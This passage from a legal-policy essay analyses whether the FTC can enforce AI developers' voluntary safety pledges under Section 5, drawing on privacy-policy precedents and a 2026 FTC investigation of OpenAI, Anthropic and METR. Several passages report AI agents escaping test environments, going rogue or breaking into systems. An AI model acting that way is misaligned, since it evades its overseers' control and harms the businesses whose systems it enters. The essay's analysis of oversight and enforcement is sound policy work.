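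This seems right about slogans, and it would also defeat a case based on the softer White House pledges, which use verbs such as "work toward" and "empower". It is a much weaker objection to the pledge on outside testing, because Sayyed accepts that ordinary deception analysis applies to express claims that could be proved false. He is thinking mainly of claims about what a product can do, but one can just as well check whether outside experts tested a model before its release. And if the FTC can find a promise in an advertising slogan, it can hardly regard an express commitment to testing as too vague. Holland & Knight (2026) observes that the FTC has moved away from broad theories about AI tools and toward concrete misrepresentations, which also favours a case about testing.

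The Seoul promise not to deploy a model above an intolerable level of risk raises another problem, because it depends on the company's own opinion of the risk. The FTC generally does not challenge honest opinions. It will act if the speaker does not hold the opinion or misrepresents the basis for it, and it generally treats expert opinions as statements of fact. A developer describing the dangers of its own model is surely speaking as an expert. If it says the risk is tolerable based on evaluations it never ran, it can't defend the claim as an opinion.

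### Whether customers care

Someone who pays for a chatbot to draft emails may not care whether outside chemists checked that it won't help make a nerve agent. If so, the broken pledge is not material to that person, and the federal test for deception requires materiality.

The FTC presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that a business would not promote something unless it thought consumers were interested. It also presumes that claims are material if they significantly involve safety. The testing pledge is an express claim about safety, so both presumptions apply in the FTC's favour.

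The developer may rebut either presumption with evidence. It could argue that it posted the pledges to please regulators, journalists and its own staff, not to influence customers. It could also argue that the FTC means a different kind of safety. The 1983 statement cites a case against Firestone about tyres, and unsafe tyres endanger the people who buy them. A chatbot that can help a terrorist endangers everyone, whether or not they subscribe, so a customer is no safer after switching to a competitor.

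The second argument proves less than it seems to. People pay more for eggs from hens that live outdoors, although the hens get the benefit. The FTC does not ask whether consumers' preferences are justified. It cites *Algoma Lumber*, a Supreme Court decision on timber sold under the wrong name, and quotes a legal commentary on the "more-or-less sentimental considerations" that ordinary people regard as important. That leaves the empirical question of how many customers care, which the FTC can answer with a reliable survey, credible testimony, or evidence that people pay more for a product with the feature than for a comparable one without it.

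The FTC could also base its case on cyberattacks, which the testing pledge covers, rather than on nerve agents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed escapes and intrusions, so a business about to give a model access to its files has an obvious self-interested reason to want independent testing. The FTC would therefore find materiality easier to show for business customers than for casual users, and for security than for catastrophic misuse.

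Sayyed's further objection concerns the FTC's discretion. The agency has committed to looking closely before it issues a complaint about a product that is cheap, often purchased and easy to evaluate, because sellers of such products want repeat customers and have little reason to lie. He thinks many AI services fit this description. He may be right that customers can easily judge the quality of the answers, but they could use a chatbot every day for a year and never discover whether anyone outside the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities.

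### Which pledges pass

The table assumes that a company still displays the pledge to customers and has broken it.

| Pledge | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report publicly on significant new models (2023) | Passes | A missing report is easy to prove, and customers can use reports to choose a model |
| Use outside experts to test major releases (2023) | Passes | The act is definite, though the company may dispute materiality |
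| Watermark AI-generated audio and images (2023) | Probably passes | It concerns a feature of the product itself |
| Restrict access to unreleased model weights (2023) | Doubtful | The act is definite, but few customers may care |
| Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit (2024) | Doubtful | The breach is plain, but the link to a purchase is weak |
| Not deploy a model above the risk threshold (2024) | Depends on the framework | The threshold must be one that an outsider can apply |
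| Partner with an outside auditor; designate a board committee (2026) | Probably passes | The text addresses customers, but sets no deadline |
| Work toward sharing information; empower safety teams; help with society's challenges (2023) | Fails | Hardly any fact could show the claim to be false |

The objections don't defeat either of the commitments that Kelley Drye singled out as actionable, testing and public reporting, provided the company repeated them to its customers. But several of the eight commitments are too vague to enforce, so the firm's broader claim that the FTC can enforce "these pledges" goes too far. The firm also admits that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have seldom ruled on this use of Section 5.

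Zweifel-Keegan likewise writes in *A view from DC* that the FTC can enforce commitments like those in the Joint Commitment of 2026. This is plausible for the pledges about the auditor and the board committee. But a company that has hired no auditor after three months can still say it is looking for one.

Companies that carry out their testing and reporting pledges also create evidence. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, Nonnecke (2023) expects them to generate extensive documentation that the FTC can use, though she acknowledges that companies have a financial incentive to present themselves favourably. A flattering report may be easier for the FTC to attack than a missing one. If a company writes that outside experts tested its model thoroughly when they had it for only an afternoon, the statement is about the past, so the difficulties with future promises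 don't arise. The FTC also regards an objective claim as deceptive if the advertiser lacks a reasonable basis for it. A developer that calls an untested model safe could therefore face a deception claim even if the model turns out to be harmless.

### Unfairness as an alternative

Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices, and the FTC can hold a company liable for them even if it signed nothing or was careful to promise nothing. The test is in 15 U.S.C. 45(n), and a guide from ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, summarises it. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

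If the FTC used this theory against the example developer for releasing its model without outside testing, it could show fairly easily that consumers cannot avoid the injury, since they cannot see which tests a developer ran. The developer would argue that the benefits of everything people use the model for outweigh any harm. But the practice at issue is skipping the test, which benefited consumers only by giving them access to the model perhaps a few weeks earlier.

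The FTC would have much more trouble proving substantial injury, because skipping a test hurts nobody if the model is safe. The agency's 1980 policy on unfairness accepts a significant risk of concrete harm as sufficient, but the FTC would have to show that this model posed such a risk, and the best evidence would probably have come from the test that the developer skipped. The case becomes simpler after an accident. If the model has broken into customers' accounts, for example, the FTC can use the number of accounts as evidence of the injury.

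Unfairness is harder still to use where the danger is that other people will misuse the model. In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could generate fake consumer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, dissented. As Zweifel-Keegan recounts, he argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and that the FTC was stretching its authority by penalising the developer of a multipurpose tool because third parties could use it to deceive. By the end of 2025 the FTC had vacated the order. A case about a model that might help someone build a biological weapon would have the same weakness, since it would blame the developer for what a third party might do.

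A model that hacks into a system during a task its developer set is different, because no third party comes between the developer and the harm. Ferguson has also rejected the idea that an AI agent's autonomy shields the company behind it. He remarked in September 2026 that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

### The limit on non-profits

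The FTC can bring a deception or unfairness claim only against a defendant within its jurisdiction. The FTC Act covers corporations that carry on business for their own profit or that of their members, which excludes genuine non-profits. However, in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court allowed the agency to act against a non-profit association that provided substantial economic benefits to its profit-making members.

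The limit on the FTC's authority over non-profits seldom helps frontier AI developers, because they sell their models through for-profit companies. OpenAI began as a non-profit, but a for-profit business sells ChatGPT. If only a non-profit parent had signed a pledge, the for-profit business could argue that it had made no promise itself. The FTC would presumably reply that customers saw the same name on both the pledge and the product.

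The limit could matter more for the organisations that test models. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation the FTC opened in 2026 covers METR, a non-profit evaluator, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Section 5 might not apply to a non-profit evaluator that exaggerated how thoroughly it had tested a model, but it would apply to a developer that repeated the exaggeration to its customers.

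## The precedent of enforcing privacy policies

The FTC has previously enforced promises that no law required companies to make. In the late 1990s, American websites began to post privacy policies, which described what they would do with visitors' personal information. Solove and Hartzog (2014) explain in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* that the United States had no general privacy statute. Federal laws covered video and cable records, but none directly protected the data that merchants such as Amazon and Macy's collected from their customers. Nearly every large company still came to publish a policy. The FTC treated these policies as statements to consumers and could challenge them as deceptive if the company did not follow them.

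Lawyers who think the FTC can enforce the AI pledges rely mainly on this history, but how much it helps them varies considerably from case to case.

### GeoCities

GeoCities hosted personal home pages for about two million members. Its application form asked for some optional details, such as income and marital status, and said that the company would not share them without permission. A newsletter also promised that "we will NEVER give your personal information to anyone without your permission." The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of GeoCities* (1998), alleged that the company sold, rented or otherwise disclosed information from the form, some of it from children, to outsiders who used it to send members unsolicited advertising.

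GeoCities was the FTC's first internet privacy case, and the company settled without admitting a violation. The settlement order prohibited further misrepresentations and required GeoCities to post a clear privacy notice and offer to delete existing members' data. The FTC announced no fine, but each later violation of the order could cost the company $11,000.

The order also required GeoCities to get a parent's consent before collecting information from children aged 12 or under. In its complaint, the FTC didn't accuse GeoCities of breaking any promise to do this. The FTC took the requirement from the industry's voluntary guidelines. An order against an AI developer could presumably make the AI industry's best practices on testing compulsory for that developer in the same way.

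### Changing a promise after people have relied on it

Gateway Learning sold "Hooked on Phonics" reading products to parents. Its website said, under the heading "Our Promise of Privacy", that it did not "sell, rent or loan" customers' personal information without their explicit consent. It also said it gave nobody information about children under 13 and would notify customers of material changes to its practices.

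According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), Gateway began renting its customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories to marketers in April 2003, along with the age range and gender of their children. On 20 June it posted a new policy, under which it might "from time to time" give customers' details to "reputable companies". It did nothing else to alert customers to the change, and it kept renting out data it had collected under the old policy. It suspended the rentals around 1 July, after earning about $4,608 from them.

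The FTC charged that Gateway had deceived customers by renting out data it had promised not to rent, acted unfairly by applying its new policy to data it had collected under the old one, and deceived customers again by failing to notify them of the change. The unfairness charge was new, and Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, summarised the principle behind it: "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played."

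The settlement applied this principle. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) explains that Gateway could not disclose data collected before 20 June 2003 unless the customer actively agreed, and that the same rule applied to any later material change. Gateway also had to give up the $4,608, and the order was to last 20 years. But the order did not stop Gateway from renting out the details of customers who signed up under the new policy. A company may drop a privacy promise for future customers, as long as it honours the promise for people who gave it their data while the promise was in force.

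The third charge may matter more for AI. Gateway's statement that it "will notify" customers was a promise about the future, like the pledge on outside testing. The FTC alleged only that Gateway had not notified customers as it said it would, and concluded that the statement was false or misleading. It did not allege that Gateway had been insincere. Gateway may well have meant such promises at first, because it had been making them since at least 2000, some three years before the first rental. If a developer accused of breaking a 2023 pledge pleaded that it had been sincere, the FTC would want to take the same approach. No judge ruled on that approach, though, because Gateway settled.

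### Google and the industry code

In 2011 Google settled charges that it had misused Gmail users' information when it launched Buzz, a social network. The resulting order barred Google from misrepresenting how far users could control their data, or how far it complied with any "privacy, security, or any other compliance program", whether the government or someone else sponsored it.

The FTC soon accused Google of violating both parts. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that they didn't need to opt out of its advertising cookie, a small file that tracks what someone does online, because Safari's default setting "effectively accomplishes the same thing". According to the FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Other Relief* (2012), Google then used hidden code to make Safari behave as if the user had submitted a form, which got around the default setting and let Google place the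 cookie.

The complaint's third count is the most relevant to AI pledges. Google said on its website that it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, a self-regulatory body whose code required members to describe on their websites how they collected and used data. Google had not described the Safari tracking. The FTC therefore alleged that Google had broken the code, and that it had misrepresented its compliance by presenting itself as a member. The FTC's complaint against the developer in the example case would be roughly the same, with the White House commitments in place of the advertising code.

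The Google case differs in two ways from a case against an AI developer. First, the count relied on the 2011 order rather than directly on Section 5, although the order prohibited the same kind of misrepresentation. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* also cites other FTC challenges to companies' claims that they followed self-regulatory advertising principles. Second, the code required Google to tell consumers something, so when Google broke it, consumers missed information they should have received. A developer that skips outside testing breaks a promise about its own laboratory, and the FTC would have a harder time showing how that affects consumers.

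Google paid $22.5 million, then the largest penalty for violating an FTC order. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, thought this far too little. The law allowed up to $16,000 per violation, and the group calculated that the maximum would exceed $3 billion even if only one Safari user in a thousand had seen the false statement. Google's advertising revenue in 2011 was $36.5 billion, so the penalty equaled less than six hours of that revenue. Judge Susan Illston nevertheless approved the settlement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Approving Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment* (2012) notes that the FTC had not alleged that consumers lost money or that Google earned significant revenue from the cookies.

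The FTC's 2011 order against Google may even apply to the company's AI pledges. Such orders usually last 20 years, which would keep this one in force until October 2031. Its clause on compliance programs covers those sponsored by the government, as the White House commitments were. Google would reply that eight pledges with no membership rules and no monitoring are not a "compliance program", and that an order about Gmail and Buzz concerns privacy. But the clause also covers security and "any other" compliance program, which weakens the privacy argument. If the FTC prevailed, it could seek penalties from Google for a first broken AI pledge without a new order.

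### Facebook's two settlements

Facebook settled an eight-count FTC complaint in 2011. Most of the promises the FTC listed were about who could see users' information. For example, Facebook told users they could limit sharing to "Friends Only", but the apps their friends used could still get the information. Two of the other promises look more like the AI pledges. Facebook claimed to certify the security of apps in its "Verified Apps" programme, and to comply with the US-EU Safe Harbor, a set of privacy principles for data transferred from Europe. The FTC alleged that both claims were false.

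Of these cases, the "Verified Apps" charge is probably the closest to one against an AI developer that failed to run a promised safety test. But Facebook claimed to check particular apps, which is easier to prove false than a general pledge to test future models.

The order, which became final in 2012, required Facebook to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy preferences and to undergo independent audits every two years for 20 years. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the order by continuing to share the data of users' friends with app developers, even when those friends had chosen more restrictive settings. Four months after the order became final, Facebook had removed a warning about this sharing from its main privacy page. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop the sharing, but the FTC alleged that the sharing continued until at least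 June 2018.

Facebook paid $5 billion, which was about a month's revenue. The new order also created an independent privacy committee on the company's board and required an outside assessor to report to the committee every quarter. Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally, with civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. The Joint Commitment he signed for Meta in September 2026 has a similar structure but includes no personal certification and no penalty.

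Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the 2019 settlement with Facebook. Some critics considered it tiny compared with Facebook's profits, according to *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge* (2019), an essay by Hoofnagle, Hartzog and Solove. For both Google and Facebook, the large penalty came only after the company had violated an earlier order.

### False claims to follow the Safe Harbor

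Under the Safe Harbor, American companies could transfer personal data from the EU if they certified to the Department of Commerce every year that they followed seven privacy principles. Like an AI pledge, the certification was a promise to a government to follow principles the company had not written. Many companies mentioned their certification in their privacy policies.

Some of these statements were untrue. In January 2014 the FTC settled with twelve companies, including three National Football League teams, that had allegedly let their Safe Harbor certifications expire while still claiming to hold them (Hunton 2014). It settled with another thirteen companies in 2015. Seven had failed to renew, and six, including Just Bagels and Dale Jarrett Racing Adventure, had never applied. The FTC later brought similar cases over the Privacy Shield, which replaced the Safe Harbor, and once announced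 settlements with five companies together.

These cases help the FTC answer one of the main objections to enforcing the AI pledges, which is that the companies made them to governments. The Safe Harbor companies were supposed to certify to the Department of Commerce, and the principles protected people in Europe. The FTC still charged the companies with misleading consumers, because they had claimed to participate in Safe Harbor in policies that consumers could read. An AI developer that lists the White House commitments on its website has done much the same.

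The 2014 cases help much less with proving that a developer broke its pledge. Kelley Drye's *FTC Targets Multiple Industries in International Safe Harbor Enforcement Actions* points out that the FTC did not accuse the companies of violating EU law or compromising anyone's data. They had said they were certified when they were not. Gordon Rees reports that the FTC alleged Fantage's statements were false from June 2012 to January 2014, when its certification had lapsed. The White House commitments have no annual renewal, so a company that signed them in 2023 can truthfully call itself a signatory whether or not it tests anything. The FTC would have to show that the company also claimed to follow the commitments, and that it didn't. The charges against Google over the advertising code and against Facebook over the Safe Harbor are better precedents for that.

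The FTC also seems to have needed prompting. Denvil (2014), in *FTC Settles Actions Against Twelve Companies for Improperly Representing Safe Harbor Certification*, notes that the first twelve settlements came less than two months after the European Commission urged the agency to step up enforcement. The EU had leverage because it could end the Safe Harbor arrangement. Britain and South Korea have no comparable way to press the FTC to enforce the Seoul commitments.

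### Whether settlements count as law

All the companies in these cases settled. Solove and Hartzog found that more than fifteen years of FTC privacy enforcement had produced hardly any judicial decisions. They argue that the settlements still work like common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case. Privacy lawyers study each settlement to advise their clients, and companies adjust their practices to match. Solove and Hartzog also argue that, contrary to the common view, the FTC does more than hold companies to their promises. In their account, the settlements have become steadily more specific, turned industry norms into requirements, and established some baseline protections that apply whatever a company's policy says.

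A letter about the Gateway case illustrates both this argument and its weakness. Someone outside the case asked the FTC to clarify that the order's opt-in rule did not apply under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. Gateway sold reading products, so the writer was evidently worried that the FTC would apply the rule to other companies. The FTC (2004) replied that it had not accused Gateway of breaching that law and that the order did not interpret it. The writer was treating the settlement as a general rule, as Solove and Hartzog would expect, but the FTC would not say that it was one.

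Legally, the critics are right. A consent order binds only the company that agreed to it, and a company may settle because litigation is expensive or embarrassing, even if it thinks it would win. Google expressly denied liability. Commissioner Thomas Rosch dissented because of that denial, but his colleagues replied in the FTC's *Statement of the Commission* (2012) that a denial has no bearing on whether the agency has reason to believe that a company broke the law. Their reply may justify accepting a settlement, but it doesn't make the FTC's belief a precedent. Judge Illston considered whether the settlement was fair, adequate and reasonable, and she deferred to the FTC, which had negotiated it. She did not decide whether Google had misrepresented anything.

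Other critics object to the method itself. Rybnicek and Wright (2014), in *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, call it a failure and want formal guidelines instead. Wright was an FTC commissioner at the time, though the article is mainly about competition law. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* supports the common-law ideal but argues that the FTC should "get closer to a true common law approach". Two companies, Wyndham and LabMD, challenged the agency's power over data protection. Hartzog and Solove wrote in a later article that how broad the FTC's powers are was a fundamental question raised by these challenges, and that it had received surprisingly little attention.

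The settlements are therefore good evidence of what the FTC will allege and what companies will agree to, but weak evidence of how a court would rule. An AI developer has more reason to go to court than Gateway had. Gateway had plainly rented out data it had promised not to rent, and it had $4,608 at stake. A developer would have much more to dispute and could easily afford the lawyers.

### Levine's warning

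Some FTC officials doubt that this history is worth repeating. Samuel Levine, then director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, spoke to an advertising industry conference on 19 September 2023, a week after the second group of companies had signed the White House commitments. In *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation* (2023), he recalled that the FTC had voted 3–2 in 2000 to ask Congress for privacy legislation. Less than eighteen months later, it dropped the request, citing the progress of self-regulation, and promised to hold online services to their own policies. It asked for legislation again in 2012, but Congress had still not passed any when he spoke. Levine called these choices "grave mistakes", though he was speaking for himself rather than the FTC.

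Levine mainly criticized what the companies promised, rather than whether they kept their word. The FTC could punish Gateway for breaking its privacy policy, but it could not make Gateway adopt a good one, and the replacement policy openly allowed the company to rent out new customers' details. He also cited a survey in which only about one in five Americans said they regularly read privacy policies, so a company lost few customers by promising less. Solove and Hartzog would reply that the FTC's orders went well beyond what companies had promised, and the GeoCities order supports them. But a company that wrote its policy cautiously had a good chance of avoiding an order altogether. AI developers can also word their commitments cautiously, and their frequent use of "as appropriate" suggests that some already do.

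Levine thought self-regulation could work if it had clear objectives, an independent body to write and enforce the rules, and backing from an outside enforcer such as the FTC. His example was the advertising industry's watchdog, to which companies regularly report their competitors' dishonest advertisements. But he saw no agreement on objectives for AI, and he thought AI companies were racing to collect more data instead of challenging each other. He also noted that the earlier privacy efforts sped up when the FTC asked Congress for legislation and collapsed after it stopped asking.

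### Where the comparison holds

| Feature | Privacy cases | AI pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Users and customers, who could read the promise on the company's own site | Governments first; customers only where the company repeats the pledge |
| Victims | Usually identifiable people whose data the company shared | Often nobody until an accident happens |
| Held under the old promise | Personal data that customers could not take back | Usually only a subscription or contract |
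| Checkability | Often visible from outside | Good for publications, poor for testing and security |

The lack of victims matters more than the difference in audience, though it doesn't defeat a deception claim. The FTC acted against the Safe Harbor companies without alleging that anyone's data had been harmed. But its unfairness charge against Gateway required an injury, and the agency relied on the unwanted mail and telemarketing calls that customers had received. Skipping a safety test doesn't cause that kind of injury. The absence of measurable losses can also reduce a penalty, as it did for Google.

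The Gateway rule on retroactive changes is the hardest part of the precedent to apply to AI developers. Parents could not take back an address they had given Gateway in 2002, but someone who dislikes a developer's new testing policy can cancel a monthly subscription. The rule would therefore rarely stop a developer from abandoning its testing pledge for future models. Suppose, however, that a hospital signed a two-year contract while the pledge was on the website, and the developer then automatically moved it to an untested model. The rule might help the hospital, because the developer would be applying its new practice to a customer it had won with the old promise, much as Gateway did, and the hospital could not easily leave.

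Some pledges are easier to check than others. The government published a list of companies with current Safe Harbor certifications, so anyone could have found out in a few minutes that Just Bagels had no current certification. A missing safety framework is about as easy to spot, but a missing outside test is harder to spot.

The FTC would probably copy its third count against Google in a case against the example developer. It would allege that the developer falsely represented on its website that it followed the White House commitments, because it released a major model without the outside testing they call for. Google paid to settle its case, and no court has tested the FTC's theory on an AI pledge.

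## What the FTC can order, and whether it will act

If the FTC brought a case against the developer in the example, the developer would probably pay no fine, however strong the evidence, because the FTC Act sets no penalty for a first deception. The agency can get an order, and then seek penalties if the company later breaks it.

### From a demand to an order

The FTC usually starts by sending a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony. The company can ask the commissioners to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

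In the example case, the FTC would want the developer's contracts with outside testers and the messages in which staff decided to release the model without outside testing. It would also want any market research on why customers chose the product, which could settle whether the pledge was material. The FTC can also send demands to the testers, who may have useful records.

If the commissioners have reason to believe the company broke the law, they can vote to issue a complaint. The FTC can try the case before its own administrative law judge. The company can appeal the judge's decision to the commissioners and then to a federal appeals court. The FTC can also sue for an injunction in a federal district court. But companies often settle before the FTC files anything, by agreeing to a consent order. The FTC publishes the proposed order, takes comments for 30 days and votes on whether to make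 it final.

### Why a first offence usually brings no fine

The FTC Act allows money awards only in particular situations:

| Situation | What the FTC must show | What the company may owe |
|---|---|---|
| First deception | Deception | Nothing, unless it agrees to pay in a settlement |
| Refunds under Section 19 | An administrative order, and conduct that a reasonable person would have known was dishonest or fraudulent | Refunds or damages for customers |
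| Repeating a practice that the FTC has already condemned | An earlier litigated order, possibly against another company, and actual knowledge that the practice was unlawful | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| Breaking an FTC rule | A rule that covers the practice, and knowledge | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| Breaking an order against the company itself | A breach of the order's terms | Up to $53,088 per violation |

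The FTC last raised the maximum penalty in January 2025. It has no rule on AI safety pledges. The third row doesn't help it much either, because the statute excludes consent orders, so the FTC can't use its settlements with GeoCities, Google or Facebook to fine an AI developer for doing something similar.

The agency used to have an easier way to get money, through Section 13(b) of the Act. That section lets it ask a federal court for a permanent injunction, and for decades courts read it as allowing them to order refunds as well. Scott Tucker, whose payday lending business misled borrowers about what they would owe, challenged that reading after a judge ordered him and his companies to pay $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorise such awards.

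That leaves Section 19, which is slower. The FTC has to start its administrative case within three years of the conduct, win it, and then go to court for refunds. Good faith is no defence to the deception charge, but it is relevant to refunds because of the "dishonest or fraudulent" standard. A developer that had reasonable grounds to think its pledge had expired might lose the administrative case and still owe nothing. If it did owe refunds, the parties would have to work out how much less the chatbot was worth without an outside safety test, since customers did receive the chatbot.

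### What an order could require

An order can go further than telling a company to stop lying. Courts let the FTC impose requirements that are reasonably related to the violation, even if the company never promised to meet them. For the example developer, an order might:

- prohibit it from misrepresenting who tested a model, when, or how far it follows any voluntary safety code;
- require a written report from a qualified outside tester before each major release, or a prominent notice to customers that there was no such test;
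- require it to tell existing customers which released models went untested;
- make a senior executive certify compliance every year, and make the company keep the testing records for the FTC to inspect.

The drafters could not simply copy the pledge into the order. They would have to define "major release", "qualified" and "outside", which the White House text left open. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required a reasonable data security programme without specifying what the company had to do. An order to conduct "appropriate" red-teaming could fail for the same reason. Defining these terms is probably the most useful thing an order would do, since someone would have to decide what the promise meant.

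The FTC is less likely to be able to make the developer withdraw the model. The agency has required companies to delete algorithms, as it did with the photo app Everalbum in 2021, but Everalbum had allegedly built them with photos it obtained by deceiving users. The developer in the example deceived people about testing, and the model doesn't contain anything obtained through that deception. An order to halt sales until outsiders have tested the model would fit the violation better, though a developer would surely fight it.

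Once the order is final, the maximum penalty for a broken promise depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose the developer skips another test and leaves a false statement on its website for 90 days. If the court counts one violation a day, the maximum is about $4.8 million, a tiny sum for a frontier developer. If it instead counts one violation for each of 100,000 business customers who received the statement, the maximum is over $5 billion. Judges also consider factors such as harm and good faith, and Google's payment of $22.5 million in 2012 suggests that the maximum is a poor guide to what a company will actually pay.

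### The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, a day after several of them had signed the Joint Commitment at the White House. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) called this the first major US regulatory action since reports emerged of AI systems going rogue. But the agency had opened the investigation in the summer, according to *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News), and before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). So the FTC was not just reacting to that incident, and it cannot have been reacting to a breach of the Joint Commitment, which had not yet been signed.

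On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials, according to an unnamed source cited by Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The source also said that the FTC would later send demands to third-party AI organisations. A spokesperson confirmed the demands but declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

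The latest known step came on 26 October, when the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies. Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, had warned them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

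None of these accounts mentions the White House or Seoul commitments, but the demands themselves are not public and may mention them somewhere in their 50 pages. The request for marketing materials is the most relevant, because a company that displayed its pledges to customers would presumably have to hand over that material. The FTC could then compare the pledges with the internal records on safeguards, which outsiders have been unable to do.

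Even so, the pledges are more likely to be supporting evidence than the main charge. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the inquiry focuses on controls over AI agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents left their test environments. He also notes that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, has repeatedly been sceptical of applying consumer law to advanced AI before anyone has demonstrated harm. An agent breaking into another company's systems would meet that objection, but the example case would not, because the developer skipped a test and no accident followed.

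No FTC order is known to rest on the 2023 or 2024 pledges, and the agency has announced no complaint in the current investigation.

### The proposed statement on steering

In a proposal dated 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed treating some ways of controlling AI models as deception, while it was also investigating whether AI companies do enough to control their models. The proposal carries out an executive order in which President Trump told the agency to explain how Section 5 could override state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

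Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the theory that a company may deceive users if it deliberately steers outputs, without telling them, toward an objective they didn't ask for and wouldn't reasonably expect. The FTC's example is a model that its developer secretly trained to correct perceived "historical injustices" when answering factual questions. Ordinary errors don't count as deception, though a company could still be liable for misrepresenting how often they occur. A state law requiring the steering is not a defence.

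A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. The law firm BCLP emphasises this part of the proposal, which regulates disclosure and does not prohibit steering outright.

Most of the published responses from advocacy groups are hostile. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that there is no unsteered model to compare with a steered one, because developers must choose which answers to reward before a model is useful. The groups regard those choices as protected speech. They ask readers to imagine the FTC telling newspapers that they had implicitly promised the truth, and must either drop their undisclosed ideological aims or print a disclaimer. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) similarly accuses the FTC of misunderstanding how developers build AI systems.

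Other critics are more concerned with discrimination. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes that removing bias makes a system less accurate or deceives anyone. Free Press (2026), a media policy group, stresses that the FTC would still have to prove a material misrepresentation or omission in each case.

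The newspaper objection is strong against a general duty of accuracy, but it wouldn't protect a developer that lied about testing. Public Knowledge and its co-signers accept that the FTC has "ample authority" over AI companies' security representations and marketing claims, which would include a statement that outside experts tested a model.

The proposal is more worrying for a developer that keeps its safety promises. The FTC's examples are about ideology, but its theory covers any undisclosed objective that users wouldn't reasonably expect. It could therefore apply to a developer that trains a model to give vague answers to detailed questions about pathogens without telling users that the model is holding back. Arnold & Porter expects companies to object that enforcement could penalise "particular views about safety or fairness".

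An open refusal would be much harder to challenge, because the user can see it. The developer could also defend the vague answers by pointing to a public report on the model's limitations, which the White House pledges already call for. But few customers read such reports, and the FTC wants disclosures prominent enough to change what people expect. A developer that corrects bias without telling users is even more exposed. The 2023 pledges asked companies to prioritise research on avoiding harmful bias, and a company that acted on its findings could now attract an FTC inquiry.

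The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is not law. The commission, which has five seats, voted 2–0 to publish it and took comments until 31 July. At the end of August the Federal Register still listed it as proposed, with no effective date, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted it since. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC intends to use Section 5, and a court could disagree.

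### Promises to one president, enforced by another

The FTC once had some protection from the White House, because its founding statute let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump nevertheless fired two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. According to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*, he told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

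Slaughter sued, but on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding six to three that the limit on removal was unconstitutional. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had upheld the limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, the agency is now as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that AI companies must immediately report and fix safety incidents.

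The ruling does not change what counts as deception. If a company still shows customers a pledge it made to President Biden in 2023, the FTC can still act on it, because it would be protecting those customers. The Facebook case is a partial precedent, since the FTC under Trump enforced an order the company had accepted under Obama.

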